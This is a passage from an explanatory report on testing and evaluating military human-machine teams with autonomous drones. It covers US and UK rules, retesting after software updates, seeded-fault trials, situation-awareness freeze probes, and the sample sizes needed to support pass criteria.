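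Suppose a launcher has three states: standby, ready and firing. An update that lets it move from standby to ready without a human command changes the transitions between states, so it might lead to a full retest. An update to the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles might leave the states unchanged. It would still need some testing, but possibly only in a simulator. Yet broad rules of this kind led to the loss of the Tornado.

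The manual requires each programme manager to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. The test strategy must list the measurements to repeat as sensors, data feeds or threats change, and include a plan for monitoring the system. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if problems appear.

If a company releases monthly updates and each crew trial lasts two weeks, testing every update with a crew would take 24 weeks a year. The directive adds to the pressure for speed by requiring tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram AI systems rapidly with new data. Automated tests are sensible for most updates, but they cannot show whether a pilot still knows what the aircraft will do. Crew trials could be kept for updates that change what people see, what they must do or what they should expect from the machine.

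### A smaller test office and faster approvals

In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The 2023 directive still makes the office responsible for standards of realistic testing, for test plans on major programmes and for directing much of the retesting after updates. With fewer people, it has to examine fewer programmes or do so less closely.

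Policies issued since then have mostly aimed to speed up approval. In July 2026 the Army told its test organisations to automate, test during development and, when feasible, accept the vendor's own data, according to MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery*. Vendor data can save time on routine checks, but it is weaker evidence about a human-machine team, because a company's own operators usually know the product better than a tired crew would.

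A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed in September bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials can give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The memo still counts a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right people, permissions and training. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

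Pentagon software rules that took effect in September 2026 require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the same rules link operational evaluation to the automated process that delivers updates. Reviewing code can catch a programming error but is unlikely to reveal how a crew will interpret a changed display.

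Responsibility for testing autonomous systems may also move. Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to unite the military's drone programmes, is due to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

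In October, the project's leaders promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", but they gave no date for operational testing to begin (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that their next deadlines concern guidance, careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. Testing close to the units that will use the drones could make trials more realistic. But an organisation that must field drones quickly has a reason to pass them, so an independent test office remains useful.

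### Britain's JSP 936 and its teaming concept

The British Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including systems that are not weapons, and sets directives for governing, developing and assuring a system throughout its life. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022.

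Two of the principles bear directly on testing. The reliability principle requires a system to perform within acceptable limits, and requires those limits to be reviewed and tested regularly, particularly when the system learns or enters a new setting. The understanding principle requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs, and designers to build in ways for them to do so. A crew trial would be a natural way to check that understanding, but the principle does not mention one.

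The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) deals more directly with human-machine teams but has less authority. It is a joint concept note, which explores how future forces might work, and it does not require projects to test anything.

### The requirements compared

The British row covers only the 2022 principles, which JSP 936 develops in more detail.

| Document | Machine | Operator | Whole team | Degraded links | After a software update |
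|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, weapons only | Yes | Services must certify training | Partly: the senior review requires a demonstration of displays, procedures and training | Not by name, but lost communications count as a cause of failure | Yes, to protect critical safety features |
| US Manual 5000.101, excluding generative AI | Yes | Yes, including the response to unexpected behaviour | Yes, but with no pass mark | Partly: simulations must cover "degraded states" | Yes, when the programme's own triggers apply |
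| UK AI principles, 2022 | Yes | Must understand the system, but no test is named | Not by name | Not by name | Regular testing as the system learns or its setting changes |

### Better enforcement or different rules?

One view is that the existing rules would be enough if the forces followed them. The US manual already requires testers to evaluate the team, and the directive's display requirements address failures seen in 2003 and 2024. Just Security argued in July 2026 that the directive needs tighter definitions, not an overhaul.

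There is evidence that the Pentagon does not consistently apply its guidance on responsible AI. Officials from ten projects answered a survey for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported. But the division responsible for the guidance had filled only three of its ten posts, and 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

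The opposing view is that the rules mainly cover the approval of systems, while accidents often come from the way people combine and use them. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the cruiser, the fighters, the radar aircraft and the data links belonged to different programmes. Each could have passed its own tests without anyone testing that strike group with a failing IFF system and a watch team that had just come on duty. CNAS (2025), a US research group, makes the related point that good technical scores for a system or its parts may not mean that it performs well in operations.

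Critics also object to the directive's central requirement that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the revision missed a chance to clarify such ambiguous language. Testers cannot judge whether a level is "appropriate" until someone specifies what the operator must know and how long they have to decide. CSIS would extend regulation to the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it, treating that chain as a weapon system in its own right.

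The present rules can miss a change in procedure that involves no change in software. The clearest example is the Patriot units' decision in 2003 to keep their launchers on standby. The directive's retesting rules apply to changes in the system, so a new procedure might not trigger them. For weapons that go through the senior review, officials must also check that someone is monitoring changes in use, but Patriot would probably be exempt from that review.

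Better enforcement would help most with the machine and its display, where the requirements are already fairly specific. The duty to retest needs to be clearer for changes in procedure and for combinations of equipment from several programmes. Programme managers could act before a new directive, because the manual lets them choose what triggers a retest. They could include any change in who gives an order, what the order does or which other systems supply the data.

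## A test plan for a teaming concept of operations

The US test manual sets no pass marks for human-machine teams, so whoever plans the trials has to decide what would count as failure. The imaginary coastal patrol, in which one pilot directs four unarmed drones with help from a ground controller and planning software, is used here as an example. Analysis on paper has already improved its rules, so that the pilot can now cancel an inspection and each approval includes the drone's number, but trials are needed to find out whether people can make the rules work.

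### Five claims that a trial could refute

"The pilot stays aware of the drones" is useless as a requirement because no result would clearly contradict it. A testable claim states who does what, under which conditions, how quickly and how often. The patrol's planners might write these five:

1. When a track stops updating, the pilot notices within 20 seconds in at least 80% of cases.
2. When a track carries the wrong identity, the pilot or controller corrects it within 60 seconds in at least 80% of cases.
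3. When a drone loses its link for up to 60 seconds, the pilot does not leave a second area unwatched in at least 90% of cases.
4. The pilot accepts at least 90% of the software's right recommendations and rejects at least 80% of its wrong ones.
5. The team reports a friendly aircraft as hostile in fewer than 1% of inspections.

The limits should come from the task. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in 20 seconds. If a drone's camera can find an aircraft up to 5 kilometres from its expected position, a pilot who takes longer than 20 seconds to notice may send the drone to empty sky. The test also needs a visible sign that the pilot has noticed, such as asking the controller for a new position. Testers should count silent noticing as a miss because it doesn't help the controller.

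Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, say the case for putting a system into service has three parts: claims, evidence, and an argument for why the test evidence applies to the system in use. They reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that the argument is the weak part for AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and may remember earlier sessions. They think the record does not support broad claims about such systems, but can support narrow claims with stated limits if test methods mature.

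The patrol's claims therefore need limits too, such as daylight, no more than eight tracks and no link outage longer than 60 seconds. Passing a test within these limits does not show that the team can handle a night patrol with 20 tracks.

### Seven seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error that testers put into a trial on purpose. Most resemble faults in the accidents and experiments described earlier.

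| Fault | How testers create it | Expected response | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale track | Stop one track's updates as the aircraft turns | The pilot asks for a new position | Seconds until the pilot asks |
| Swapped label | Exchange the labels of a tanker and an unknown aircraft as they pass | The pilot or controller compares the labels with a drone's photograph and corrects both | Seconds until both are right; actions taken on a wrong label |
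| Silent IFF fault | Hide half the friendly replies without raising an alarm | The controller queries an aircraft known to be friendly, then warns the pilot that silence means little | Seconds until the warning; friendly aircraft called hostile |
| Lost link | Cut Drone 3's link just after it receives an order | The pilot treats its position as uncertain and holds the other drones in place | Minutes in which a second area is unwatched |
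| Ambiguous order | The controller, following a script, says Drone 2 "could take that one" | The pilot asks whether this is an order | Share of pilots who ask before acting |
| Confident wrong advice | The software recommends, with high confidence, a drone that lacks the fuel to return | The pilot checks the fuel and picks another drone | Acceptance rates for wrong and right advice, kept separate |
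| Watch handover without a fault report | A new controller takes over during the IFF fault, and the old one, following a script, does not mention it | The new controller asks about the IFF and links, and tests them | Share who find the fault within two minutes |

Filling in the third column also tests the concept of operations. If the planners cannot agree on what the pilot should do about a stale track, the concept lacks a rule for that case, and it would be unfair to fail a crew for how it responds.

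Some runs should contain no faults. A pilot who questions every track would catch all the stale ones but would also overload the controller, and only fault-free runs show how many of those questions were unnecessary. Fault-free runs also stop crews from assuming that something must be wrong.

The Arizona State experiment on training provides a model for scoring. Johnson and colleagues set a time limit and a required solution for each fault in advance. In the simulated cyber-attack, a team had ten minutes to tell an outside intelligence contact that the drone was heading for an enemy waypoint, get it back on course and take a good photograph. Observers recorded only "overcome" or "not overcome". This scoring is simple and hard to dispute, but it gives a team that needed ten and a half minutes the same result as one that never noticed the attack, so the patrol's testers should also record the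 time each team takes.

All the Arizona teams also faced the faults in the same order, so the researchers could not fully separate a fault's difficulty from the effects of practice or fatigue. The patrol's testers can avoid this by presenting the faults to each crew in a different order.

### From a tabletop to a live exercise

The cheapest trials should come first, because they find the mistakes that would waste the expensive ones.

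In a **tabletop exercise**, the pilot, the controller and the software's engineers sit around a map while a leader reads out events. Before discussing an event, each person writes down what they would do and what they expect the others to do. Suppose the leader announces that two drones are chasing one aircraft. If the controller writes "the pilot will recall Drone 3" and the pilot writes "the controller will tell me which one to recall", the team has found a gap in its rules within minutes. But a tabletop exercise cannot show whether the pilot would notice the second drone leaving to join the chase, because the leader has just announced it.

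In a **Wizard-of-Oz study**, a hidden person plays the part of the planning software. Testers can then produce each fault at the right moment, which real software would not do reliably, and change a message overnight without reprogramming. They can learn how people respond to the messages, but not how often the real software will be wrong. A person may also be too slow to imitate a recommendation that changes every few seconds. The method can take a lot of time, too, as each of Johnson and colleagues' 30 teams needed a session of about seven hours.

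In a **simulation with real crews**, trained pilots and controllers use the actual software. This is the only stage where testers can run hundreds of trials and know exactly where every aircraft is. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Military Times, 2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft against a human-controlled enemy force. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. These results are encouraging for that kind of formation, but the article notes that the study did not show that a working brigade could do the same.

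People may also behave differently in a simulator even when their scores are similar. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, had 28 people guard computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half worked on foot in the real buildings and half in an on-screen replica. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, though with only 14 people in each, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in a monitoring room and watched the robots' cameras, while those in the replica kept moving between rooms and found the task more mentally demanding. For the patrol, this is a reason to record how pilots work in the simulator, including where they look and whom they ask, and to check whether they work the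 same way in the air.

Testers can combine real and simulated aircraft before risking a full exercise. According to Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, in December 2025 the US Navy flew two real drones, directed by a virtual F/A-18, against two simulated enemy aircraft. A similar trial of the patrol could show whether two real drones respond correctly to a cancel order, without the risk of them hitting a crewed aircraft.

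A **live exercise** adds real radios, weather, noise and fatigue. It can also disprove a planning assumption built into the simulator. In 2024 the US Army expected to need two control vehicles for every two robotic combat vehicles, but a unit that tested them decided it needed three, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024).

But live exercises are small. In an October 2026 flight, an F-22 pilot directed only one drone, a YFQ-44A, and the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or simulated combat tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The flight showed that orders can get through, but a flight like that could not test the patrol's third claim, because a pilot with one drone cannot leave a second area unwatched. Even with four drones, a week of flying might produce 20 inspections,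 far too few to measure a 1% failure rate. Live exercises are better used to check whether the simulator was realistic, by repeating some of its trials and comparing the results.

The plan should require each stage to succeed before the next begins. The Air Force Test Center describes such a progression for the YFQ-44A's missile shot: flights carrying an inert weapon, then checks of the data link in a simulated environment, then a live launch.

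### Teams, people alone and the machine alone

Testers can learn little from a team score of 86% until they know what the people and the software would have scored separately, so the patrol test needs at least two comparisons. In the "people alone" group, the pilot and controller choose drones without the planning software. In the "machine alone" runs, each of the software's recommendations takes effect automatically. Those runs need no crews, because testers can replay recorded situations through the software.

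*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that developers should test both the machine alone and the team, because the two tests answer different questions. It proposes measuring a team's accuracy, the time and resources it uses, and how stable its performance is across conditions. It suggests saving trials with real participants for systems that are nearly ready or for establishing a baseline, and using cheaper substitutes while the design is still changing.

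Suppose each arrangement handles the same 100 inspections, 20 of which contain a seeded fault:

| Arrangement | Routine inspections right (of 80) | Seeded faults handled (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Machine alone | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Team | 76 | 10 | 86 |

The team appears best on these inspections, but a fifth of them contained faults, and the share in service would be much lower. If it were 1%, 10,000 inspections would include 9,900 routine ones and 100 with faults. The machine alone would get about 248 routine inspections wrong and miss 90 faults. The team would get 495 routine inspections wrong and miss 50 faults.

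The team therefore makes about 248 more routine errors but catches 40 more faults. That is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than about six times as much harm as a routine error. A missed fault probably does if it leads the pilot to treat a tanker as a bomber, and the routine error is sending the second-best drone. Testers should publish both columns so that commanders can make this judgement themselves.

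Testers should assign crews to the two human groups at random. If the same crews work both with and without the software, half should start without it. Otherwise practice could explain the result, as it may have in the first DASH sprint. Another group could use the software under the old rules, without the cancel order, to show whether the new rules help.

### Freezing the simulation to measure divergence

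Seeded faults show whether the team recovers, but not what its members believed at the time. To find out, testers can stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the pilot and controller separately what is where. They then compare the answers with the machine's data and with the simulator's record of the true situation. The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988.

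Suppose the testers freeze the patrol a minute after Drone 3 lost its link:

| Question | Truth | Machine's data | Pilot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Drone 3? | 12 km outside its area | In its area | In its area | Both wrong in the same way |
| What is track 18? | Friendly tanker | Unknown | Friendly tanker | Only the pilot is right |
| How much fuel has Drone 1? | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | About an hour | Only the machine is right |
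| Which area has no drone? | Area 3 | None | Area 2 | Both wrong in different ways |

The first row is a false agreement, which would look like a success if testers compared the pilot's answer only with the machine's. Suppose the pilot and the machine each answer the same 120 questions. Both are right on 84, only the machine is right on 12, and only the pilot is right on 9. They are wrong in different ways on 6 and in the same way on 9. They therefore agree on 93 questions, or 78%, but both are right on only 70%.

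The testers must decide beforehand what counts as right, such as a position within 2 kilometres. They should also accept "I don't know" as a separate answer, because a pilot who knows that Drone 3's position is uncertain is much better off than one who confidently puts it in the wrong place.

The questions and the timing of the freezes should vary so that crews cannot prepare. Dallas and colleagues froze each 15-minute run four times and asked two of six possible questions each time. Some freezes should come when nothing is wrong, or crews will infer a fault from the freeze itself.

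In a live exercise, the ground truth has to come from separate recorders on the aircraft. If testers use the team's own tracks instead, any mistake in those tracks will be scored as correct.

### Objections to freezing

Many military requirements mention situation awareness, but operational testing has no standard way of measuring it, as Mantua (2023) notes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which covers 14 earlier reviews and at least 477 studies, found 38 measurement tools. It found more evidence of validity for freezing, which means pausing the task to question participants about the situation, than for any other technique.

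One of the analyses it summarises looked at 152 studies in which researchers expected a difference in awareness, for example between two displays. Freezing detected the difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the method properly. Endsley wrote that analysis of a method she had invented, and studies that found no difference may have been less likely to be published. Salmon's *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* also supports the method. It compared three techniques on a planning task, and only the freeze produced scores that correlated significantly with performance. Scores from the three techniques did not correlate with one another, so the techniques were probably measuring different things.

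The most serious objection to a freeze is that it tests memory. A good pilot may not memorise Drone 1's fuel level, because the display always shows it, and would then fail a question that a glance could answer. Testers can reduce this problem by leaving out exact readings and asking only about things the pilot needs to have in mind, such as which area is unwatched.

Freezing also interrupts the work. In Endsley's analysis, none of the 11 studies that checked for harm to performance found any, but other reviewers still worry that freezing changes what people pay attention to. The patrol's testers can check for such effects by freezing only half of the runs and comparing how crews handle the faults with and without freezes.

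Finally, nobody can freeze an aircraft in flight. Dallas and colleagues managed it in real buildings by signalling people to stand still and checking a chest camera afterwards, but a fighter pilot needs another method:

- **Questions during the task.** A controller asks by radio, "Which area is Drone 3 in?", and the testers time the answer. This suits a live exercise, but the question may remind the pilot to look. In Endsley's analysis, such questions detected 64% of expected differences, and six of 15 studies found that they harmed performance or added to the workload.
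- **Eye tracking.** A camera records whether the pilot looked at the stale track. It runs continuously without interrupting anyone, but a pilot can look at a symbol without understanding it.
- **Self-rating.** Pilots rate their own awareness after the flight. This is cheap and easy, but the ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. A pilot who believed a false picture would probably give a high score.

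None of these should decide whether the patrol passes. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. A pilot may understand the situation fully and still act too late. The five claims therefore depend on what the team does, and the freezes help explain any failure.

### How many trials the claims need

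The fifth claim, that the team reports a friendly aircraft as hostile in fewer than 1% of inspections, needs the most trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. With no failures in 299 trials, this bound is 1%. When there are no failures, 3 ÷ n approximates the bound.

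A single failure in 299 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but a crew that is careless in one trial is likely to be careless in others. Suppose each crew (one pilot and one controller) does m trials, and results within a crew correlate at r. The effective number of trials is then the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. If 20 crews do 15 trials each and r is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4. The 300 trials count as 125 independent ones, and the bound after no failures is about 2.4%.

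| Crews | Trials per crew | Total trials | Count as | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 | 1.6% |
| 48 | 15 | 720 | 300 | 1.0% |

Extra trials with the same people soon add very little. At this correlation, 20 crews can't count as more than 200 independent trials, however long they work, so they can't support the fifth claim. Forty-eight crews can support it with 720 trials. If each trial takes ten minutes, that is 120 hours in the simulator, less than the roughly 210 hours that Johnson and colleagues' 30 teams took. Finding 96 trained people would probably be harder than finding the simulator time.

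The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Testers could estimate the actual correlation from the Wizard-of-Oz study, where crews will fail often enough to show whether the failures cluster.

Comparing two groups requires a different calculation. Suppose people alone detect 60% of stale tracks and the designers hope the team will detect 80%. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent trials in each group is approximately:

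n = 7.85 × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2] ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² = 79

Each group needs about 80 independent trials. Twenty-four crews with five trials each would provide 120 trials, equivalent to about 86 independent ones at the same within-crew correlation. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 60% to 70%, would take about 350 independent trials per group.

Johnson and colleagues calculated before recruiting that they needed nine teams in each of their three groups, and they used ten. They based the calculation on comparing average scores over five missions, which is a reasonable way to study communication. Ten teams per group would be far too few to compare a yes-or-no result, such as whether a team overcame a single fault. If six out of ten teams overcame it in one group and eight out of ten in another, chance could easily explain the difference.

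### Rules for passing, stopping and retesting

Testers should write down the pass mark before the first trial. For the first claim, the pilot must notice at least 80% of stale tracks. If they required only 80 detections in 100 trials, a team whose true rate was 78% would often pass. A safer rule requires 87 detections in 100 independent trials. A team with a true rate of 80% would then pass only about 5% of the time, while a team with a true rate of 90% would pass about 88% of the time. However, a team at 85%, which meets the claim, would fail more often than it passed, and only a larger trial would reduce that risk.

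The patrol should pass only if it meets all five claims. Averaging the results would let excellent performance on stale tracks make up for calling friendly aircraft hostile.

Testers may stop a trial early if the team has already failed, but not because it is doing well so far. After the 14th miss, a team can no longer reach 87 out of 100, so there is no point in continuing until somebody has fixed the problem. But if testers check the score five times and stop as soon as it looks good enough, they can more than double the chance of passing a team that should fail.

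Flight tests need a separate stopping rule for safety. A safety officer with a separate, correct picture should watch every run and end it if a drone comes too close to the fighter or leaves the test area. One code word should cancel all the seeded faults at once, because a crew with a real emergency must not have to wonder whether it is part of the test. Testers should not seed faults in the systems that keep aircraft apart.

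A team that fails can try again after a fix, but the new test should use new situations and, if possible, new crews. Otherwise the team may pass because people remember where the faults were. Testers should also report every attempt, because a borderline team with a 5% chance of passing by luck each time has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

After the patrol enters service, the kind of change should determine how much of the plan to repeat:

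| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Bug fix that alters no recommendation in replayed situations | Machine-alone replay |
| New version of the software that recognises aircraft | Replay, with separate results for tankers, then claims 2 and 5 with crews |
| New display or button | All five claims in the simulator |
| New rule about who gives an order | Tabletop exercise, then every claim the order affects |
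| Another unit's radar or data link joins the patrol | IFF and link faults in the simulator, then a live check |

The fourth row covers changes of procedure, which the official retesting rules may miss.

Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent with a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody updates it. They suggest giving evidence an expiry condition and making a named person responsible for any remaining uncertainty. The patrol's results could expire after a year, or as soon as the share of recommendations that pilots accept moves more than five percentage points from its level in the trials.

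### Rare events and enemies who adapt

Even a test with no failures leaves a considerable risk. With a failure rate just under 1%, a patrol force that makes 5,000 inspections a year would call nearly 50 friendly aircraft hostile each year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

Seeding faults makes rare situations common enough to test, but the trials measure only how often the team fails once a fault is present. If a silent IFF fault affects 2% of patrols and the team misses 30% of such faults, the fault will go unnoticed in 0.6% of patrols. The 30% comes from the trials, but the 2% has to come from maintenance records or experience in service.

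The 30% may also be too optimistic, because crews in a trial know that testers are watching and probably expect something to go wrong. A controller who has seen the IFF work perfectly for six months will be less alert. Long, uneventful runs would give a more realistic figure, but each would use hours of simulator time to test one or two faults.

An enemy can also choose which fault the team faces. Suppose the team handles six of the seven seeded faults 95% of the time and the seventh 40% of the time. Its average is 87%, but an enemy who knows how to cause the seventh fault can make the team fail 60% of the time. For faults an enemy could cause, the lowest score is therefore more useful than the average.

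Testers can also have people play the enemy, as the Army's researchers did. This opposing team should see the earlier results and be free to combine faults, for example by jamming Drone 3's link just before an aircraft enters the drone's area. The team will find weaknesses that a fixed list would miss. But it has only a few weeks and relies on its own side's ideas about tactics, while a real enemy may have years to prepare and equipment the testers have never seen.

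### What monitoring in service adds

Richard and colleagues conclude that some evidence about an AI agent can come only from using it, so the decision to field it has to remain open to revision. They recommend introducing the agent in stages, monitoring its behaviour, and remeasuring its normal performance at intervals. The patrol could start with two drones in quiet airspace and add the others once the records from service match the trial results.

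Those records would show how often links drop, tracks go stale and pilots override the software. They would also show slow changes. Suppose pilots accepted 85% of recommendations in the trials and accept 97% a year later. To find out whether the software has improved or the pilots have stopped checking it, reviewers could pick 50 accepted recommendations at random each month and work out which were right.

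Service also provides more trials than any simulator could. After 3,000 inspections without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to about 0.1%, provided the inspections resemble independent trials and someone would have discovered any failure. The second condition is hard to meet. A friendly pilot may complain if the team calls the aircraft hostile, but the patrol's records will not show an intruder that slipped through an unwatched area.

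The air force could look for such misses by occasionally sending one of its own aircraft along the coast as an intruder, without telling the patrol's crew and with the fighter's weapons made safe. One flight a month would soon expose a team that misses half of all intruders. But if the team caught all 12 in a year, it could still be missing as many as 22% of intruders.
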